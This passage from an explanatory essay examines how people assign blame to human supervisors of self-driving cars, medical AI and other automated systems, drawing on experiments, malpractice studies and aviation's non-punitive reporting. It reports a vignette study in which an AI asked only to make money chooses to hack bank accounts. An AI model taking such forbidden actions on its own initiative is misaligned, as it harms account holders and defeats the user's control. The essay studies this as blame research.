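People who want supervisors to answer for harm can accept Elish's idea, because it applies only to someone with little control. The Tesla driver in *Benavides* could see the junction clearly, and nothing about Autopilot forced him to speed up or reach for his phone.

Other drivers neglect their duty too. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* compares news reports of crashes from 2015 to 2025. Distracted driving was a factor in 28.7 percent of the crashes involving partly automated cars and 9.8 percent of those involving other vehicles. Speeding was a factor in 24 and 13.1 percent, respectively. Automation may cause some of the distraction by making the driver's job dull, but that hardly excuses speeding. The true differences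 may be smaller, since journalists are probably more eager to report a crash if the driver had trusted the car too much.

Excusing every supervisor would also make people working near the robots less safe, because a supervisor could ignore alarms without consequences. The critics may have an overwhelmed supervisor in mind, and the defenders a careless one. Assigning blame fairly requires telling the two apart, which some evidence suggests ordinary people find hard.

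### Whom people blame

Awad and Levine (2020) asked Americans about imaginary crashes in which a car kills a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who was supposed to correct the first one's mistakes, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver about equally whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more.

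The first experiment had 786 participants, who rated blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100. A machine that drove badly scored 68 if the second driver was also a machine, but 57 if a human had failed to correct it. By contrast, a human who failed to correct the main driver scored nearly the same whether that driver was a machine (about 73) or another human (74), according to *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In the largest experiment, with 2,000 participants, humans scored less than three points higher than machines.

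In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022), Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tested whether people blame a driver less when the driver can hardly take over in time. Each of 250 participants read one of five stories in which a car drove itself well for a long time, suddenly told the driver to take over, and crashed. The driver had been attentive in some stories and distracted in others, either by the car's entertainment system or by daydreaming.

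Participants recognised that distraction made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but they didn't hold the driver less responsible. They rated the manufacturer about 56 points below the driver on a 100-point scale, and the car about 65 points below. They blamed drivers who daydreamed about as much as drivers who chose to read the news or look for a podcast. Many reasoned that the driver had agreed to supervise the car and should have known what the manual required. Most participants had rarely or never driven such a car, so their views may change with experience.

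In later experiments, participants do not always blame the human more than the machine. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies with 628 people, using stories about driving, medicine and war in which a human and a machine each acted independently. Participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, regardless of whether that was the human or the machine. In the third study, the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

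Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, even found cases where people blamed the AI much more than its user. Their British and American participants read about an AI that hacked bank accounts. The user had ordered the hacking in some versions and had only asked the AI to make money in others. The table compares average ratings from these stories with those from the first driving experiment, in which ratings combined blame and causal responsibility.

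| Story | Human | AI or machine | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine drives badly and human fails to correct it | 73 | 57 | Awad and colleagues |
| Human drives badly and machine fails to correct it | 78 | 53 | Awad and colleagues |
| User orders AI to hack accounts | 87 | 47 | Carro and Lagnado |
| User asks AI to make money, and AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 | Carro and Lagnado |
| AI asks human to make money, and human chooses to hack | 94 | 26 | Carro and Lagnado |

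The results probably conflict because the humans had different jobs. The drivers had a duty to watch the road and the car, and they failed to do it. The user who asked the AI to make money had done nothing obviously wrong. A duty to watch makes a supervisor easy to blame, because any failure to stop the system looks like a breach of that duty, while the engineers' mistakes may never come up. This explanation is untested, since none of these experiments changed only the duty to watch. It also doesn't explain why Awad and Levine's participants blamed the human more when both drivers had failed.

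Which parties the story mentions may also matter. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer that had skipped its security tests, and a user who had left the AI unsupervised. Participants judged that the developer caused the harm about as much as the AI did. They held this user less responsible than the user in a story that did not mention a developer, even though this user was more careless. Participants in the study by Beckers and colleagues could also blame the manufacturer, but the stories didn't describe anything specific it had done wrong.

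### Doctors who overrule an AI's warning

Mock-juror studies are closer to a real dispute because participants have to decide a lawsuit. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one in which more than 1,300 people considered radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In one case, the radiologist had overlooked bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56 percent of participants sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI, and half did when an AI system had also missed the bleeding. Nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found the bleeding and the radiologist disagreed.

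The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but the AI's warning made it look less excusable. Leonard Berlin, a radiologist, noticed something similar long before AI, according to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*. Once someone points out an abnormality on a scan, jurors can see it for themselves and find it hard to excuse an expert who missed it.

Knowing how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong made participants more lenient toward the radiologist. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleeding, half of the participants without this information sided with the patient, compared with a third of those who had it. Hearing evidence about the system's error rate could therefore make a court's judgment fairer.

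How a radiologist uses the AI also affects how people judge the radiologist's mistakes. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes an experiment in which 282 people judged a radiologist who had overruled a correct AI warning. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7 percent sided with the patient, compared with 52.9 percent when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. The experiment can't show whether people valued the independent first opinion or just the extra effort.

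Similar studies have tested how people judge doctors who follow or reject an AI's advice on treatment. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) analysed the answers of 1,356 American adults about a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor had been on a seven-point scale. When the AI recommended the standard dose, a doctor who accepted the advice scored 5.77 and one who rejected it scored 3.87. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, the difference was much smaller, with 5.09 for accepting and 4.55 for rejecting.

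*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study in 2023 and 2024 with 2,808 people, including 248 German doctors. German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries, so the doctors' views matter there. They too thought it more reasonable to accept advice to give the standard dose, by 6.03 to 5.31. Among Americans, the gap had shrunk from 1.9 points to about 0.7.

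A doctor worried about lawsuits might conclude that it is safer to agree with the AI. That helps patients when the AI is right. But if the AI wrongly reports bleeding in the brain and the doctor agrees, a stroke patient may go without a drug that dissolves the clot. Fear of blame could weaken the independent judgment the hospital wanted from the doctor, who may already be inclined to trust the machine. Some supervisors can't protect themselves even by agreeing. Htin writes that social workers using predictive software are accused of ignoring the data if they overrule it and a tragedy follows, and of enforcing bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

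All these experiments used short written stories. A real jury hears witnesses and deliberates, and may reach a more balanced result. The *Benavides* jury put a third of the fault on Tesla even though the driver had admitted being careless.

### How the threat of blame changes behaviour

Liability can make a supervisor put away a phone, learn how the alarms work or refuse to watch more machines than one person can manage. It can also make a supervisor stop the system too often. Suppose it costs $2,000 to halt a warehouse's robots for a check, and an accident would cost $1 million. A halt is worthwhile if

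probability of an accident × $1,000,000 > $2,000

which means any risk above 0.2 percent. But the supervisor has different costs to consider. Suppose the supervisor would personally owe $50,000 after an accident, while a needless halt brings only complaints that he or she would pay $25 to avoid. The supervisor will then halt the robots at any risk above 0.05 percent, a quarter of the sensible threshold.

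If the employer deducts $500 from the supervisor's bonus for each needless halt, the threshold rises to 1 percent, and the supervisor will let dangerous situations continue. Personal liability can offset an employer's pressure to keep the machines running, but it can easily be too large or too small.

Medicine provides some evidence of defensive behaviour. *Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment* (2005) surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits. Of these, 93 percent said they practised defensive medicine, such as ordering unnecessary tests, and 42 percent said they had restricted their work in the previous three years, for instance by giving up risky procedures or avoiding complicated patients. These doctors were angry about the cost of insurance and may have exaggerated. Still, the best-qualified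 supervisors might similarly refuse to oversee the riskiest AI systems, where they are most needed.

The evidence that lawsuits make doctors more careful is weak. Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (2020), and most found no link between a greater risk of liability and better care. But insurance usually pays these claims, so the threat of a lawsuit might have more effect on an uninsured supervisor.

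In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin found much stronger evidence that the certainty of being caught deters crime than that the severity of the punishment does. This suggests that regular checks of Uber's cabin video, with modest discipline for using a phone, would probably have influenced its safety drivers more than a remote chance of prosecution. Neither would do much to keep drivers' minds from wandering, because people don't daydream on purpose.

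Blaming the supervisor can also give companies less reason to make their systems safer. Awad and Levine worry that juries will be too lenient towards carmakers when both the driver and the car fail. They point to the period before the 1960s, when Americans attributed crashes to bad driving and manufacturers had little reason to make cars that protected people in a collision. Regulation eventually forced them to. A fine or a failure-to-prevent offence could similarly give an AI company a reason to improve its system even when the supervisor was careless.

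### What aviation gained from not punishing reports

People who expect punishment for a mistake have a reason to hide it, and if they do, others can't learn from it. Aviation learned this from a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

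The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a system for reporting such incidents. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could punish them, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports and removing the names. The FAA waives the penalty for a pilot who reports a violation within ten days if it was unintentional and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must also have had no violations in the previous five years. NASA has received more than two million reports and used them to issue thousands of safety alerts.

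Denmark offers a clearer before-and-after comparison. A 2001 law required pilots and air traffic controllers to report incidents, but made the reports confidential and protected the people who filed them from punishment. Controllers filed about 15 reports a year before the law and 980 in the first year under it, according to *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (2003) by Nørbjerg, who worked for the Danish air traffic control company.

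Danish controllers had evidently been keeping quiet about most incidents, since they are unlikely to have become 65 times more careless, although the duty to report may explain part of the increase. It is harder to show that the reports prevented crashes. The risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by about 83 percent between 1998 and 2008, and officials partly credit shared safety data, but airlines also bought better equipment and improved training in those years.

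### Where "just culture" draws the line

Aviation's approach, called "just culture", protects honest mistakes but not recklessness. A 2014 EU regulation on reporting aviation incidents protects front-line staff whose actions fit their experience and training, but states that "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated". It also generally bars employers from punishing staff on the basis of incident reports.

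The safety engineer David Marx, who helped bring the idea into medicine, also separates honest errors from risky habits, which people fall into because they no longer notice the danger or think it is justified. Applied to people who watch AI systems, the scheme might look like this:

| Behaviour | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Approves a well-disguised payment near the end of a long shift | Support the supervisor and change the workload |
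| Risky habit | Approves familiar commands without reading them, as colleagues do | Coach the supervisor and stop rewarding speed |
| Recklessness | Sees an alarm that names the wrong account and goes back to a film | Discipline the supervisor, or prosecute if the harm is serious |

The psychologist James Reason recommends asking whether other people with the same training might have done the same. If so, punishing one of them achieves little, because the next person will probably make the same mistake. The answer isn't always obvious, as the case of the safety driver in Tempe shows. If she was reading Uber's work messages, as her lawyers said, that looks like a risky habit the job encouraged, whereas watching television at the wheel would be much closer to recklessness.

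Just culture also judges the behaviour rather than the result, so it treats a supervisor who ignores an alarm as equally reckless whether or not anyone gets hurt. Criminal law usually gives more weight to the result. Uber dismissed some of the drivers it caught breaking its phone ban, but only the one whose car killed someone faced criminal charges.

Non-punitive reporting could be less effective for AI supervisors than for pilots. A pilot who descends too early usually finds out, but a supervisor may never learn that an action they approved was harmful, so employers would have to search their logs for near misses as well as rely on reports. Pilots also risk their own lives, so they have a reason to be careful even when nobody punishes them.

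The FAA's waiver doesn't apply to accidents, so it doesn't help decide who should answer once someone has been hurt. It could still help people find faults before anyone is hurt. Htin proposes that deployers report major AI failures and near misses to a central database, partly because companies can otherwise hide them in internal logs or behind confidentiality agreements. Such a rule would work better if it also protected the employees who know what happened. The reform that Australia is exploring would protect companies that come forward, but it would do little for a supervisor who fears being fired by their company.

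No published study appears to have measured whether people who supervise AI systems catch more errors when they face personal liability, or whether they report more errors when they don't. A large company could test the second question fairly cheaply. It could promise half of its review teams that it won't punish honest mistakes they report, plant the same harmful requests in every team's work, and compare how many of the requests each team catches and how many misses it reports.
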